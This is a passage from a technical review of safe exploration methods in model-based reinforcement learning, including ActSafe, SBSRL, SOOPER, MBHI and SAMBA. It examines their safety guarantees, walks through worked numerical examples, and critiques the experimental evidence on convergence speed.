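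This is the strongest result in this section for safety during training, but the tasks had only two to four state variables. CRABS also needs a safe policy to start from and a person to define the disaster states. Luo and Ma do not claim to guarantee safety, since the optimiser may miss a violation and the ensemble may be wrong. They also found that an accurate dynamics model was much harder to learn in tasks with more variables.

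### What if the search finds nothing?

An ideal search would run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever it found a disaster, it would add the example to the training data with a heavy penalty and start again. With a competent learner, the search would eventually find no more disasters, as long as some policy can avoid them all. But the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If the wind can push the puck in any of eight directions at each of 50 steps, there are 8⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) possible sequences.

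Practical methods replace this exhaustive search with an optimiser or a trained adversary, and rely on it to find disasters at least as well as real-world operation would. A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. If 300,000 random episodes contain no failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under the same conditions is below about 1 in 100,000. An optimiser's attempts are not a random sample, so the engineer cannot calculate a failure rate this way when it finds nothing. It may have been stuck in one part of the search space.

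Experiments by Huck and colleagues, who sorted the collisions into up to nine types, show how this can happen. In one set-up, the robot overtook the worker with its larger laser scanner switched on. Random testing found seven types of collision there, and the improved search found only five. An engineer relying on the search alone would have missed at least two types, even though the search was usually better at producing collisions.

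The model may also be wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports that world models can predict a robot's success rate fairly well but still misrepresent which failures occur and when. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for ordinary starting states and actions that make a model's predictions fail, and *PROWL* (2026) trains an adversary to find prediction errors, then retrains the model on them. PROWL works best when the adversary has to stay close to normal behaviour, because an unrestricted one finds errors the model can't usefully learn from. ReQueST's realism term serves a similar purpose.

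Another option is to check the search against a few real tests. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, point out that a failure in a simulator may be harmless in reality, while a scenario that looks safe in the simulator may fail. Their method trains a second model, called a surrogate, on the real tests carried out so far. It then estimates the severity of a new scenario from similar ones:

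estimated severity = surrogate average + β × (wider simulator average − matched simulator average)

The matched average covers the same scenarios as the surrogate's average, while the wider average comes from extra simulator runs. The factor β depends on how closely the simulator's results follow the surrogate's, and is zero if they are unrelated. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average severity of 0.40, the simulator gives 0.60 for the same scenarios and 0.70 for the wider set, and β is 0.8. The estimate is 0.40 + 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.48. The method chooses scenarios that look severe and differ from those already tested, runs them on the real system and updates the surrogate.

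Parashar and colleagues found up to twice as many failures as the best competing method with the same number of real tests. In two of their four tasks, however, the "real" system was also a simulation. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses a similar correction, and warns that the method can be slow to adapt in complex systems if the initial surrogate is poor.

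These corrections require real tests that are likely to end in failure. If the failure would be a disaster, the tests would need a harmless substitute, such as a foam dummy for a pedestrian or the plastic cup that Rahtz and colleagues suggest.

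## Can active exploration be guaranteed safe?

CRABS caused no violations in its tests, but Luo and Ma could not prove that it never would. Xu and colleagues left a theoretical guarantee for MBHI to future work. ActSafe, which As and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, has a proven guarantee. Under certain assumptions, every policy it tries in the real environment keeps its expected cost within a fixed budget, from the first episode onwards.

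### Averaging and pessimism

MBHI blocks an action only if the highest average disaster probability along the imagined rollout reaches 0.96, or 0.99 for the four-legged robot. Suppose the four dynamics models lead to probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40. The mean is 0.84, so MBHI allows the action, although three of its four models predict an almost certain disaster. Even if those three gave a probability of 1, the fourth would have to give at least 0.84 for MBHI to block the action at the 0.96 threshold.

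ActSafe instead uses *pessimism*, judging a policy by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts. The worst prediction here is 0.99, so a pessimistic rule with the same threshold blocks the action.

MBHI misses this case partly because its threshold is high. A threshold of 0.8 would also catch it, but with more false alarms. In practice, the averaging did little visible harm in the puck tasks, where MBHI came close to zero disasters.

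Pessimism also makes a proof possible. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, the true risk can't be higher than the worst prediction, but it can easily be higher than the average, because most of the other models may predict less risk than the one that matches reality.

When Thomas and colleagues judged actions by the worst case, their agent became too cautious to explore. ActSafe deals with this by exploring to reduce uncertainty, which makes the worst case less extreme.

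### How ActSafe explores

ActSafe starts with at least one policy that is already safe, which engineers might get from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. It also needs a dynamics model with a margin of error. In the version with the proof, the model is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. Any function that stays within βσ of μ everywhere counts as a plausible model, where β sets the width of the margin. For example, if the puck's predicted position μ is 0.320, σ is 0.002 and β is 3, a plausible model can predict any position from 0.314 to 0.326.

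Before each episode, the practical form of ActSafe looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

maximise U(π, f) over all policies π and plausible models f,
subject to C(π, f′) ≤ d for every plausible model f′

U(π, f) is the expected total uncertainty σ over an episode if the environment behaved like f. C(π, f′) is the expected total cost if it behaved like f′, and d is the budget. So the agent chooses the most informative policy that stays within the budget even under the least favourable model.

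ActSafe deliberately uses a different model in each of the two lines. It is optimistic about exploration, so it assumes the model under which the policy would encounter the most uncertainty. For safety, it assumes the model under which the policy would do the most harm.

The agent follows the chosen policy for one episode, adds the data to its record, updates the model and solves the problem again. It ignores the task reward during this phase. After a fixed number of episodes, it replaces U with the expected reward and keeps the safety constraint.

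In MBHI, a large enough exploration bonus can outweigh the mask that shrinks it near danger, whereas in ActSafe no amount of information justifies breaking the safety constraint.

### How the safe set grows

The *safe set* contains the policies that the agent can judge safe on the evidence so far. The best policy may lie outside it at first, so the agent has to enlarge the set before it can use that policy.

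In the theoretical version of ActSafe, a new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P(π′) is the highest cost that any plausible model predicts for π′. D(π, π′) is an upper limit on the difference between the true costs of π and π′. The limit depends on how much their actions differ.

For example, take a budget of 25 and a known policy whose true cost is 8. A new policy behaves similarly enough that its cost can differ by at most 10:

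| | Predicted cost of the known policy | Worst case plus 10 | Is the new policy admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploring | 3 to 24 | 34 | No |
| After exploring | 6 to 11 | 21 | Yes |

The new policy was safe all along, because its true cost was never more than 18, but the agent couldn't yet rule out models in which it was unsafe. In the puck example, the agent could brake gently well away from the black area to rule out models in which the brakes barely work. Policies that pass closer to the area would then qualify as safe. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that learning a model and enlarging the safe region are not separate tasks.

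The proof of safety takes one line:

true cost of π ≤ true cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

The first step follows from the definition of D, the second from pessimism and the third from the admission rule. Since the initial policies are safe, repeating the argument after each episode extends the guarantee to every policy added to the set.

This rule would enlarge the set extremely slowly in a long task. D grows with the square of the episode length because it allows for a small difference in one action changing all the later costs. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, the budget is 25, the cost is at most 1 per step, and a change in the action changes the next state by no more than the same amount. Even if the known policy has zero cost, a new policy's actions could then differ from the known policy's by only about 1/40,000 of the standard deviation of the environment's noise.

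The practical version therefore drops the comparison with known policies and tests each new policy directly against every plausible model, as in the constraint above. A policy can pass this test without resembling any known safe policy, so the policies that pass aren't always a subset of the theoretical safe set, although As and colleagues describe them as one. The guarantee doesn't depend on this, because the true cost can't exceed the worst prediction if the true dynamics are among the plausible models.

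### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem in As and colleagues' paper rests on three main assumptions:

- The dynamics and costs are smooth, with known limits on how quickly they can change, and the environment's noise follows a bell curve.
- The uncertainty is *calibrated*, meaning that the true dynamics f* stay within the model's margin of error throughout training, with probability at least 1 − δ. A Gaussian process meets this condition if the dynamics are regular enough in a precise mathematical sense.
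- At least one initial policy is safe.

The first part of the theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

C(πₙ, f*) ≤ d for every episode n

where πₙ is the policy used in episode n. The second part concerns reward. Let T be the number of steps in an episode. After n episodes, ActSafe can find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best policy reachable in k expansions of the safe set, provided that

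n / (Iₙβₙ⁴) ≥ K(k + 1)T⁶ / ε²

Iₙ is the most information that n observations could provide about the dynamics, and K collects constants such as the noise level and the largest possible cost. As and colleagues believe this was the first proof to cover both safety and the amount of experience a model-based method needs when states and actions are continuous.

The bound grows with the sixth power of T, so it is enormous for long tasks. In the proof, the error in the predicted cost is roughly proportional to T³/√n. If T doubles, T³ grows eightfold, so n must grow 64-fold to keep the error the same. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies T⁶ by a trillion. Real tasks may need far less than this worst-case bound, but the bound doesn't give a useful estimate of how long training will take.

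The safety guarantee also doesn't rule out disasters, because it limits only the average cost of each policy, and individual episodes can still exceed the budget. Separately, δ is the risk that the true dynamics are outside the plausible set, in which case the guarantee fails altogether.

Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve the problem, because it conflicts with the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve. Such noise has no maximum size, so it always has a tiny chance of pushing the puck into the black area. Every policy therefore has an expected cost above zero, which leaves the agent with no safe policy to start from.

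The theorem also doesn't guarantee the best safe policy overall, because some safe policies may be unreachable. For example, a motorcycle can stop before a ditch or jump it at full speed, but at low speeds it falls in. An agent that starts with the stopping policy and makes only small safe changes will never discover the jump.

### ActSafe in experiments

In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, each with ten episodes of exploration. One was to swing up a pendulum without letting it turn too fast. The other was to swing up a pole attached to a cart without moving the cart too far from the centre.

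ActSafe had no safety violations during learning. A version without pessimism, which planned with the model's average prediction, broke the safety limits. So did OpAx, an earlier method that explores in a similar way but has no safety constraint. In the pendulum task, ActSafe and OpAx both covered much of the range of possible states, but only ActSafe stayed inside the safety boundary. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than the other two methods.

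Removing pessimism was enough to cause violations, which is good evidence that it matters. But the experiment doesn't test the theorem exactly, because the program replaced the strict constraint with a large penalty and estimated the worst case by taking the worst of a limited number of random simulated trajectories.

The version for camera images is further from the theory. It replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural world models, and approximates the worst case by adding a penalty to the predicted cost:

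pessimistic cost = predicted cost + λ × disagreement between the models

A large enough λ would make this a true upper limit, but nobody knows how large λ must be for a neural network, so the researchers treated it as a setting to tune. Nothing guarantees that the ensemble's uncertainty is calibrated either. The proof does not cover this version, which As and colleagues present as a heuristic application of the same ideas.

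The ActSafe experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 safety violations. After a warm-up period in which violations didn't count, ActSafe exceeded the limit much less than the other methods in every task. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, but had far fewer violations. The results were similar with a four-legged robot, though those tests left out a box-pushing task that all the competing methods failed to solve.

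A robot could spend 25 steps in a hazard zone in every episode and still meet the budget of 25, which is generous if the cost represents a disaster. The Safety Gym results therefore show that ActSafe can limit unsafe behaviour when it learns from images, but they provide little evidence about outcomes that must never happen.

Safety also depended on the optimiser. ActSafe uses a *log barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the budget. As and colleagues tried replacing this with a more common method that adjusts the penalty during training, and the agent no longer stayed within the budget throughout learning. In another experiment, they trained the agent in one simulator for 300,000 steps, then changed the strength of its motors and the damping of the floor. Without the log barrier and pessimism, the agent didn't always stay safe after the change.

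### Enforcing safety on a sample of models

ActSafe's constraint covers infinitely many plausible models, which no computer can check one by one. The heuristics that make it practical break the link with the proof. Vignola and colleagues designed Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL) to repair this link. It draws M complete dynamics models at random from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe in each of them:

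C(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, 2, …, M

This works if at least one sampled model is within an error ζ of the true dynamics. The safety margin Δ allows for that error and grows in proportion to ζ and to the square of the episode length. As real data arrive, the program adjusts any sampled model that falls outside the margin of error, which makes the constraint less restrictive over time.

How many samples are enough? If each has probability q of being close to the truth, the chance that all M miss is (1 − q)ᴹ. To keep this below δ, the program needs

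M ≥ log δ / log(1 − q)

The sample must be close in every state variable at once, so q shrinks quickly as variables are added. If the chance is 1 in 10 for each variable and δ is 0.01, the numbers are:

| State variables | q | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | About 46,000 |
| 7 | 0.0000001 | About 46 million |

Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their experiments with Gaussian processes. For 30 to be enough at the same confidence, each sample would need a 14% chance of being close in all variables at once. They point out that their formula covers the worst case and that far fewer models were enough in practice. But because they used fewer than the formula requires, their experiments don't carry the full guarantee, and neither do ActSafe's.

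SBSRL also changes how the agent explores. It maximises the task reward from the start, but a second constraint requires the policy to encounter at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this requirement, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise the agent gives up some reward to learn more. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because the agent then has little left to learn from safe behaviour.

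Vignola and colleagues prove that, with enough samples and under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, every policy stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − 2δ. They also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, with a policy close to the best one reachable through safe changes.

In the pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL stayed within the safety limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks. SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

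The main experiments used a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover: they drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following one sampled model throughout. A separate comparison suggests that this did little harm, because following fixed models, as in the proof, also produced no violations and earned similar rewards. Drawing new models before every episode produced no violations with the pendulum but a few small ones with the cart.

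For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of five neural networks, again without a guarantee. They first trained each agent on recorded data, then let it continue learning in five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. SBSRL stayed within the limits across 25 runs per task. In the cart task, five networks were enough, and a larger ensemble kept the agent further from the limit but slightly reduced its reward.

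SBSRL was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to reach a goal. The car received 60 commands per second, and delays in its controls and sensors made it hard to predict. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres, so "safe" meant avoiding hard crashes. SBSRL started with 25,000 recorded steps of driving by a safe but mediocre policy. It then improved on that policy over 75 episodes, in three separate runs, while its average cost stayed within the budget. A version that used only the average estimate incurred higher costs.

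### Falling back on a safe policy

ActSafe and SBSRL must classify a whole policy as safe before the agent uses it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which lets the agent try a policy that might be unsafe and interrupts it in time. SOOPER needs a *prior policy*, which is a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The prior policy must be safe under every model that seems plausible at the start.

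Before each action, SOOPER adds two quantities:

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy

If the cost so far plus the pessimistic estimate of future cost is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, an agent that has accumulated a cost of 10 and has a pessimistic future cost of 12 can take the action, because the total is 22. If it has accumulated 12 and the pessimistic future cost is 14, the total is 26 and the prior policy acts instead.

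SOOPER resembles model predictive shielding, except that it measures the remaining budget instead of requiring the backup policy to avoid all unsafe states. Its estimate of future cost includes a penalty for model uncertainty. This penalty shrinks as SOOPER collects more data, so the prior policy has to intervene less often.

SOOPER trains the agent's own policy in imagined rollouts. A rollout ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 30 and the agent can safely earn 50 by a different route, it learns to take that route. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while pursuing the task.

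Wendl and colleagues criticise ActSafe for separating these activities. ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of the final policy, so the agent could perform arbitrarily badly while it explores. They measure the total loss over N episodes, called *cumulative regret*:

regret(N) = Σ [ reward of the best safe policy − reward of the policy used in episode n ]

With high probability, SOOPER provably keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, and its regret grows no faster than Γ^(7/2) × √N, where N is the number of episodes. Γ measures how much the model can still learn, and grows slowly for many smooth systems. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on total regret and halve the bound on average regret per episode. As in ActSafe, the proof assumes calibrated uncertainty and limits only the expected cost, so an individual episode can still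 exceed the limit.

Wendl and colleagues tested a neural-network version of SOOPER in five simulated tasks. They trained each prior policy with altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, then continued learning with the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also did so. It still stayed within the limit when the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. It also worked in a cart task where the agent saw only small greyscale images.

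On the real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a prior policy from a simulator, and the average cost stayed within the limit in five runs. It also improved on a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded real steps.

The experiments suggest that the prior policy helps the agent learn as well as preventing accidents. In one navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned much faster than a method whose backup controller simply braked, although both stayed within the limit. Agents that learned a policy from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a safe backup. When imagined rollouts did not end at the point where the prior policy would take over, the agent received no signal that its behaviour would trigger a takeover, and costs remained high in both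 the cart and race car tasks.

Vignola and colleagues later compared SOOPER with SBSRL after preparing both with the same recorded data. SBSRL stayed within the limits and earned more reward than the safe methods it was compared with. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so tests by other groups would be useful.

### From average cost to every state

The developers of SBSRL and SOOPER both name safety in individual states as an open problem for their methods. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind in a more restricted setting. Each state has a safety value g(s), which must never fall below a threshold h. The agent starts in a set of safe states and adds a new state s if there is a state s′ such that

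l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the safety value at s′, and L limits how quickly the value can change between neighbouring states. If the estimate is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and L is 2, every state within 0.15 of s′ qualifies as safe. If more data raise the estimate to 0.9, this distance grows to 0.2.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits is then safe, which is much closer to a ban on disasters than a limit on average cost is. But the proof requires the agent to move only between states it has already certified as safe. When the agent controls a fast puck, choosing a safe destination isn't enough, because momentum may carry the puck somewhere else.

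The safety value also has to change gradually. In Rahtz and colleagues' example, a porcelain cup is safe while the robot grips it but can't be saved a moment after the robot lets go. If the value drops that abruptly, L must be very large, and the agent can certify almost no states as safe beyond those it has observed.

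## Does active exploration make learning converge faster?

ActSafe ignores the task reward while it explores. The argument for this is that a better model and a larger safe set let the agent learn the task faster afterwards. Xu and colleagues report faster learning with MBHI, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of exploration. Better evidence comes from other methods, mostly on tasks where rewards are rare.

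### Four measures of speed

Convergence speed usually means the number of environment steps an agent needs before its performance stops improving. Safe exploration methods also differ in how many labels a person must supply, how many disasters the agent causes before it converges, and how much computing time they need. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

An agent that converges faster can still cause more disasters during training. Suppose a cautious agent converges after 400,000 steps and causes one disaster per 20,000 steps, while a bolder agent converges after 200,000 steps but causes one per 5,000. The bolder agent causes 40 disasters before it converges, and the cautious agent causes 20. Disasters may also continue after convergence. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with STEVE kept causing disasters after their performance levelled off.

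Faster convergence doesn't reduce the number of labels MBHI needs, because the person finishes labelling before normal training begins. Reducing the number of labels is easier in a method like ReQueST, which chooses what to show the person.

A method that learns in fewer steps can still take as long to train if it needs more computation. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues trained each of their policies in under 12 hours on one graphics card. SAMBA needed only 5,000 real steps for its robot arm. At 20 steps per second, those would take about four minutes, so computation could easily take up most of the training time. At the same rate, an agent that needs a million steps would take about 14 hours on a real arm. Saving steps is useful when each one wears out a machine or risks an accident, but much less so in a fast simulator.

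### MBHI against HIRL

MBHI learned faster than HIRL in the task where the puck can stop in a single step, which Xu and colleagues attribute to active exploration. Both methods used the same learning algorithm (STEVE), blocker, planner for replacing blocked actions, and separation of safe and unsafe experience. Their safety checks also had identical settings and looked one step ahead, so longer imagined rollouts can't explain the difference.

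But the two methods also penalised danger differently. HIRL penalised the agent only when it blocked an action. MBHI subtracted a penalty at every step, based on the blockers' average disaster probability p:

penalty = p if p is below 0.92
penalty = 100p if p is 0.92 or higher

MBHI blocks an action only when p reaches 0.96. At p = 0.94, an MBHI agent loses 94 points, almost as many as for a real disaster, while a HIRL agent loses nothing. The MBHI agent therefore gets a large penalty before the blocker has to intervene and a small one everywhere else.

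Xu and colleagues' tests suggest that this penalty affects learning speed. When they removed it, the agent scored above the 50 expected of an agent that ignores the forbidden zone, but its results varied widely and it never reached the best policy. The agent had learned about the zone only because the blocker sometimes mistakenly let it in. Adding a mild penalty made learning more efficient. Xu and colleagues note that a graded penalty can speed up convergence when other rewards are rare, as they are for the puck.

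Multiplying the penalty near the obstacle by a larger factor reduced disasters but made the policy harder to learn. Xu and colleagues also lowered the 0.92 boundary, which widened the zone of heavy penalties. Each reduction slowed learning, because the agent had less room to move and had to find a longer way round. Beyond a certain point, widening the zone did not prevent any more disasters.

The penalty could therefore explain some or all of MBHI's advantage over HIRL. It could also have slowed MBHI down, in which case exploration helped more than the learning curves indicate. Xu and colleagues tested different penalties, rollout lengths and planners, but never removed just the exploration bonus. They report learning curves over five runs but not the number of steps to convergence, so the size of the speed-up is also uncertain.

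### How large was the bonus?

Another reason to doubt that exploration made the difference is the weight MBHI gave it. MBHI multiplies the ensemble's variance by a coefficient before adding it to the reward, and this coefficient was 50,000 for the puck with weak acceleration but only 10 for the puck that can stop at once.

A rough calculation shows how little a coefficient of 10 can do. The puck moves at most 0.025 per step, so if all four models make physically possible predictions, the variance of its next position is at most 0.025² = 0.000625. The same limit applies to its velocity, which gives a total of 0.00125. The weight λ on exploration is never more than 0.5, so the largest possible bonus is

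0.5 × 10 × 0.00125 ≈ 0.006 points per step

Even if the agent collected this bonus at every step forever, the discounted total with γ = 0.99 would be about 0.6 points, compared with 100 for reaching the target. A blocker that gave open floor a disaster probability of 0.02 would penalize it by more than the biggest possible bonus.

This estimate would be too low if the program rescales the puck's position and velocity before it measures the variance, or if the models make impossible predictions early in training. A small bonus can also matter when the agent has no other reward to follow. Still, the bonus was probably tiny in the only task where MBHI and HIRL had the same safety check. In the other four tasks, MBHI looked further ahead than HIRL, so the two methods differed in three ways instead of two.

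### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment is simple. It would train four versions of the agent on the puck that can stop in a single step:

| Version | Penalty | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| HIRL | Only for blocked actions | No |
| HIRL with a graded penalty | At every step | No |
| HIRL with exploration | Only for blocked actions | Yes |
| MBHI | At every step | Yes |

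Comparing MBHI with the second version would show the effect of exploration with the graded penalty, and comparing the third version with HIRL would show its effect without that penalty. The two effects may differ because both the bonus and the penalty give the agent something to learn from before it first reaches the target.

The researchers would need to set λ to zero in the versions without exploration. MBHI multiplies the task reward by 1 − λ, so removing the bonus without changing λ would leave the task reward scaled down. They should also try several exploration coefficients and use fewer than the 100,000 random steps at the start of MBHI. The puck is so simple that the models may have learned most of its dynamics from those steps.

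For each run, researchers should record the steps needed to reach a fixed score, such as 90% of the best possible, along with the number of disasters and the computing time up to that point. Five runs per version would probably be too few. By a standard statistical calculation, five runs per version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if it is about twice the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 17 runs per version, which is practical with a simulated puck.

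### Exploration when rewards are rare

As and colleagues provide a more direct test of exploration. They took three Safety Gym tasks and removed much of the reward that normally guides the robot:

| Task | Ordinary reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | For any progress towards the goal, plus 1 per step within 0.3 of it | The same, but progress counts only within 0.45 of the goal |
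| Press a button | For any progress towards the button, plus 1 per step within 0.3 of it | 1 per step within 0.1 of the button |
| Push a box to a goal | For approaching the box and for moving it towards the goal, plus 1 per step when it is within 0.3 | The same, but approaching the box counts only within 0.5 of it |

ActSafe did far better in all three tasks than a greedy version that skipped the exploration phase. It exceeded the safety limit only once, in the first task. The description suggests that the greedy version had the same safety constraint. If so, this comparison isolates the effect of the exploration phase.

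A fourth task compared more kinds of exploration. The agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart, and earned a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart near the centre. It also paid a small cost for large actions. This makes the task especially hard for a greedy learner, because until it finds the reward, all it can learn is that pushing the cart costs points. As and colleagues compared four ways of collecting data:

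| Exploration | How the agent chose actions | Did it find a useful policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | For the task reward only | No |
| Uniform | At random during exploration | No |
| Optimistic | For the task reward plus an uncertainty bonus | Yes |
| ActSafe | For uncertainty first, then for the task reward | Yes, the best of the four |

The comparison between the greedy and optimistic agents is the closest to the one missing from the MBHI experiments, since MBHI also adds a bonus to its task reward. Here the agent learned the task with the bonus but not without it. The comparison between the optimistic agent and ActSafe tests whether it is better to explore first or to explore while pursuing the reward. Its result may depend on how well the researchers tuned the size of the bonus.

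The uniform agent's results show that collecting varied data isn't enough to learn a good dynamics model. Its random pushes didn't produce one, even though it had more freedom than ActSafe to enter unsafe states while exploring. Since the two agents differed in both safety and exploration, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

These experiments measure what an agent achieves with a fixed amount of training. They show that exploration can determine whether an agent learns at all, but they don't measure how much it speeds up learning.

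### Most of SAMBA's saving came from the model

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues report that SAMBA reduced samples by "orders of magnitude" compared with earlier methods. Their results make it possible to see how much of this came from exploration, because they also tested simpler versions of the same learner. The table gives the number of real steps used in training:

| Method | Pendulum | Cart with double pendulum | Robot arm |
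|---|---|---|---|
| Five model-free methods | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| PlaNet, a neural world model | 100,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Gaussian process model | 2,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Gaussian process model with safety constraint | 1,800 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| SAMBA (also with exploration score) | 1,600 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Nearly all of the saving came from using a Gaussian process model, which took 167 to 500 times fewer steps than the model-free methods. The exploration score saved a further 11% in the first task, 17% in the second and nothing in the third. Even the 17% is uncertain, because the counts of 5,000 and 6,000 steps appear to be rounded, and the true difference could be anything from almost zero to almost 2,000 steps. The model-free methods all have the same count, which looks more like a fixed training budget than a measured point of convergence.

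The exploration score had a clearer effect on safety. Besides lowering the safety cost of training, it improved the finished policies. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 steps and counted those spent in the unsafe region:

| Task | Without the exploration score | SAMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Cart with double pendulum | 1,200 | 850 |
| Robot arm | 1,400 | 1,200 |

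SAMBA's finished policies therefore still spent between 8.5% and 15% of their time in the unsafe region. They also earned lower average returns than policies trained without the exploration score, at −2.27 compared with −0.57 for the robot arm and −27 compared with −25 for the cart. An agent can converge quickly to a policy that achieves less, so steps to convergence are comparable only between agents that perform similarly, and the robot-arm agents did not.

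### How much exploration is enough?

A 2026 experiment by Vignola and colleagues varied the amount of exploration directly by changing how much uncertainty SBSRL requires of each policy. Setting this requirement to zero produces a greedy agent with the same model and safety constraint, so the comparison isolates exploration better than any of those above.

In the pendulum task, a moderate requirement worked best. A very small one slowed learning and reduced the agent's total reward during training. A very large one also hurt performance, because soon no safe policy could meet it. SBSRL drops the requirement when this happens, and the agent then behaves as if the requirement had been zero from the start.

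Active exploration made little difference in the first training episode, because the greedy policy already reached enough situations where the model's predictions were uncertain. When the model has had almost no training, any behaviour provides useful data. Active exploration becomes useful later, when the agent's usual behaviour yields little new information but the model is still poor in situations that behaviour doesn't reach.

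This result also suggests that exploration can help when rewards are not sparse. The pendulum's reward changes with every small change in its angle, but a weak motor can't push the pendulum straight up. It has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up speed, so the agent must sometimes move away from the goal. Exploration seems to help when following the reward doesn't lead to a good policy, which can happen even if the agent gets a reward at every step.

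SBSRL led ActSafe in this task partly because ActSafe did not pursue the reward in its first three or five episodes. Adding an exploration bonus to the task reward, as SOOPER by Wendl and colleagues does, avoids that delay. Vignola and colleagues object that such bonuses need careful tuning, because the agent keeps exploring irrelevant places if the bonus is too large and stops exploring too soon if it is too small. SBSRL's requirement also has to be tuned, although they found that the method is not very sensitive to it.

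### Does safety slow learning down?

A drawback of safe active exploration is that the safety constraint limits what the agent can try. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, study this drawback in a model-free method with no exploration bonus. They train a critic to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, and to overestimate it for actions that are rare in the recorded data. The agent samples an action from its policy and carries it out only if the estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

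They also prove a bound on how far the agent's return can be from the best possible return V* after T policy updates:

V* − V_T ≤ (1/T) × [ log|A| / η + 1/(1 − γ)² + K(λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λ_{T−1}) / η ]

Here |A| is the number of possible actions, η is the learning rate and λ_t is the weight on the safety penalty at update t. The first two terms also appear in the bound for ordinary reinforcement learning. The third is the cost of safety, and its factor K satisfies

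K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4γ√(2δ) / (1 − γ)²

where χ is the permitted probability of failure and δ limits how much the policy can change in one update. A stricter limit means a lower χ and a higher K, so the bound allows slower convergence.

However, χ has almost no effect in this formula. If γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second part of K is about 5,600, while reducing χ from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.1. If stricter limits slow learning noticeably, they probably do so through the penalty weights λ_t, which stay high for longer when the limit is hard to meet.

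Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that safety only mildly slows convergence, because λ falls with every update and its sum is therefore bounded. The sum may not be bounded, though, because λ can keep falling without approaching zero. If λ levels off at 0.1, its sum grows in proportion to T, and the third term never drops below 0.1K/η, however long training lasts. λ should level off like this when the safety limit permanently prevents the agent from earning more reward. The bound is therefore most reassuring when safety and reward don't conflict much.

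In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, agents trained with stricter limits (lower values of χ) had fewer failures but gained reward more slowly. Failures occurred even at χ = 0, because the critic was inaccurate at first, but they fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes. At a limit of 3%, the method learned about as fast as, or faster than, an algorithm with no safety constraint, and it failed much less often.

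They also prove that if the permitted failure probability at step t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the total number of failures after T steps grows in proportion to √T. Four times as much training would then cause only twice as many failures. This would help an agent that must train for a long time, but it still allows failures.

### When a safety constraint speeds learning up

A safety constraint can also help an agent learn faster. As and colleagues compared ActSafe with OpAx, which explores for information without a safety constraint, on the sparse cart-pole task. ActSafe learned a good policy after a million steps of exploration. OpAx failed after a million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had fewer states to explore, so it reached the rewarding ones sooner.

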